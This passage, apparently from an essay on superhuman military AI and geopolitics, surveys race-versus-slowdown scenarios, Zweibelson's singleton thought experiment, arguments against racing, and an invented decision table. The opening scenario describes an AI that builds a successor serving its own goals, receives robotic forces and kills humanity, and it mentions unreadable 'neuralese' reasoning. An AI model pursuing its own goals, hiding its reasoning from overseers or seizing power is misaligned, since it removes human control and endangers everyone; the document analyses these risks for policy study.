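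In the "race" ending, the committee accepts superficial fixes to the AI and keeps using it. The AI builds a successor that serves its own goals, and the government, fearing China, gives the successor factories and robotic forces. Once it no longer needs people, it kills them. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using the suspect AI, brings in outside researchers, and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. Those models remain under control, and the United States still ends up ahead.

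Alexander (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, identifies the form in which AIs think and communicate as a pivotal choice. Developers could require AIs to use language that people can check, or allow "neuralese", a faster internal code that people cannot read. He also expects a few insiders at the leading laboratories to make the decisions about safety, because openly available models would be too far behind to act as a check.

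The outcome of the story therefore depends on whether people can trust their AI, and military AI matters mainly for what happens afterwards. In the race ending, it gives a misaligned system the physical means to do without people. The slowdown ending is only partly reassuring. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* matches it to a scenario in which one country gains hegemony and the leaders of its AI project shape the rest of history, so whether the transition is good depends on what those few people do with their power.

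In *The Singleton Paradox*, published in a Marine Corps University journal, Zweibelson (2023) imagines a race between countries to build a superintelligent AI that would take over all important decisions, including those about war. The outcome would depend first on whether the AI served all of humanity, only the nation that built it, or only itself. It would also depend on how the AI dealt with rival projects. The AI might persuade other countries to abandon them in return for protection, or destroy them, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

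In the best case, war would disappear after some forty centuries. But Zweibelson doubts that people could tell whether they were free. An ant colony in a museum, he writes, cannot know that it is not in the wild. He also points out that nuclear deterrence has always involved humans on both sides, who share some basic outlook on life, so the other nuclear powers might not keep to the old balance once one country had handed its decisions to an AI.

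Zweibelson considers an alliance to prevent superhuman military AI the most far-fetched of his scenarios, because he sees no precedent for that kind of restraint. This is too strong, since governments have banned biological weapons, blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space, as Aguirre points out, even if some have cheated. Zweibelson also says that nobody can predict what would happen once a superintelligence was in control. If so, his article cannot show whether the outcome would be good or bad. It does identify the last decisions people would make, which are what goals to give the AI and whether to hand over command at all. He thought in 2023 that those decisions were probably decades away, but many forecasters now expect them much sooner.

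Scenarios are poor evidence of how likely an outcome is. Detail makes a scenario easier to believe but less likely, because each added detail could turn out differently. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11% chance of happening. The decisions where a scenario branches may still be useful, because many other scenarios could include the same decisions.

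*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* works out which strategies superpowers and smaller powers would choose if they failed to coordinate, to avoid relying on a single scenario. It argues that this is easier than most forecasting because access to AI would overwhelmingly determine the result, and because the leader's advantage would keep growing once AI did most AI research. The method depends on access to AI being that decisive. If Fearon is right that a weaker country could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, or Weisiger is right that factories would limit an AI-directed army, a forecast based on AI alone will be wrong about who can coerce whom.

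### Arguing from the worst risks

Rendall and colleagues offer no overall probability. They argue that the United States should avoid starting a race to superintelligence because it could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. They acknowledge that AGI could also bring peace, for example by making countries so rich that they had less to fight over. But they think losing control of the AI could be far worse than losing the race or provoking a war, since it could end in human extinction.

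Their argument is precautionary. They quote a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. They think even someone who considers a danger of this size improbable would be foolish to ignore it. This is a reasonable case for caution, but it leaves open how much a country should give up for it. A government that thought a rival's victory would be almost as bad as extinction could use the same reasoning to justify a race.

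Rendall and colleagues share Aschenbrenner's fear that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, but note that an American monopoly could also serve an American dictator. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires Washington to want a safety agreement once it has won. They find little sign of that in the Trump administration, which says it seeks "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment.

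Their case against racing is weakest on the risk of losing, because a country that refuses to race can also end up behind. Their conclusion therefore depends on their judgement that China does not yet seem to be racing. If China began an all-out effort, the danger of losing would count in favour of racing, while the dangers of war and loss of control would still count against it.

They also concede that the effect of superintelligence on relations between states is very hard to predict. They suggest that people who speculate about whether it could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Some of their advice holds despite this uncertainty. They want countries to share solutions to alignment, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing would help whether or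 not a race had begun, since no country gains if its rival loses control of an AI.

An article in Lawfare argues that racing to build AGI is less attractive than its supporters suggest, whether or not AGI upsets nuclear deterrence. If it does not, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If it does, AGI will gravely threaten international security whoever wins. This argument leaves out some of what is at stake. A winner who could not rule the world might still gain a great deal in limited disputes. And if deterrence did fail, Aschenbrenner could accept that the race would endanger everyone and still care who held power afterwards.

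In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for aims that both sides of the debate could accept. They argue that for humanity to benefit from AI, people must be able to live alongside it and keep a meaningful say over their future, and competing powers must have a security system stable enough to give them the chance to build such a world.

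With superhuman military AI, it would be hard to achieve both stability and human choice. Goertzel's guardian might provide stability, but it would leave people little say. A world in which every country kept full control of its own AI could preserve human choice but be too unstable to last. A military AI could also win every battle and still fail by these two standards. The standards do not settle how much freedom a government should give up for stability, or how much stability for freedom, when it cannot have both.

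Rivals may at least share the aims. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026) highlights a common interest of the United States and China in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". Fudan University in Shanghai published this summary with a Chinese version of the RAND report. The translation does not mean that the Chinese government endorses the report. But the common interest is a more promising basis for talks than an American offer of second place, because neither country would have to admit defeat.

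### Compared with what?

Much of the disagreement about superhuman military AI comes from unstated comparisons. The list of arguments for autonomous weapons compares robots with human soldiers doing the same job. Aguirre compares a world full of autonomous weapons with one in which a treaty binds every country, and he dismisses unilateral renunciation as a straw man. Aschenbrenner compares American superintelligence with Chinese superintelligence. All three could be right, because each makes a different comparison.

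Suppose that a government puts the chance of a good transition at 50% if it builds superhuman military AI as soon as it can, allowing for how its rival would react. It also estimates the chance in three other situations. The figures are invented:

| Alternative | Chance of a good transition | Effect of building now |
|---|---|---|
| No country has superhuman military AI | 80% | Harms, by 30 points |
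| Both countries get it later | 70% | Harms, by 20 points |
| Only the rival has it | 30% | Helps, by 20 points |

The same decision can look disastrous or beneficial depending on which row of the table is used. The first row is best suited to judging whether the technology is good for humanity and how hard to work for a ban. It is a poor guide for a government acting alone, which cannot bring about the world that row describes. A ban would also be hard to define, because a sufficiently capable civilian AI could plan a military campaign or search for weaknesses in a network.

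Politicians most often compare having superhuman military AI with letting a rival have it alone, and that comparison can justify almost any risk. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. The comparison is fair only if the rival would go ahead alone and its AI would obey it. It also overlooks the possibility that the rival will get the AI sooner by stealing it from whoever built it first.

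A government cannot choose an outcome from the table on its own, because if it holds back, its rival may hold back too or may take the lead. With the table's figures, holding back is better if the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. If a rival's monopoly would leave only a 10% chance of a good transition, the rival would have to be more than two-thirds likely to hold back. Inspections and evidence about what China is doing therefore matter more to the decision than a general view of whether military AI is good or bad.

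Who holds the AI inside each country also matters. *Possible worlds after prediction take off* describes three possible world orders that differ in how the ability to forecast events with AI is distributed between and within states. A table that treats "the rival" and "the government" as single actors omits the distribution within states. A domestic ruler who controls the only superhuman military AI may be as dangerous to citizens as a foreign ruler who does.

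Waiting also helps only if people use the time. The 70% in the table depends on researchers learning more about how to control superhuman military AI, and governments finding ways to check on each other, before both countries have it. If neither happens, the countries will run the same race a few years later, and the chance of a good transition may still be about 50%. Holding back would then gain nothing, even if the rival were certain to do the same. If alignment takes as many years as Lifland expects, a short delay might leave the chance much closer to 50% than to 70%.
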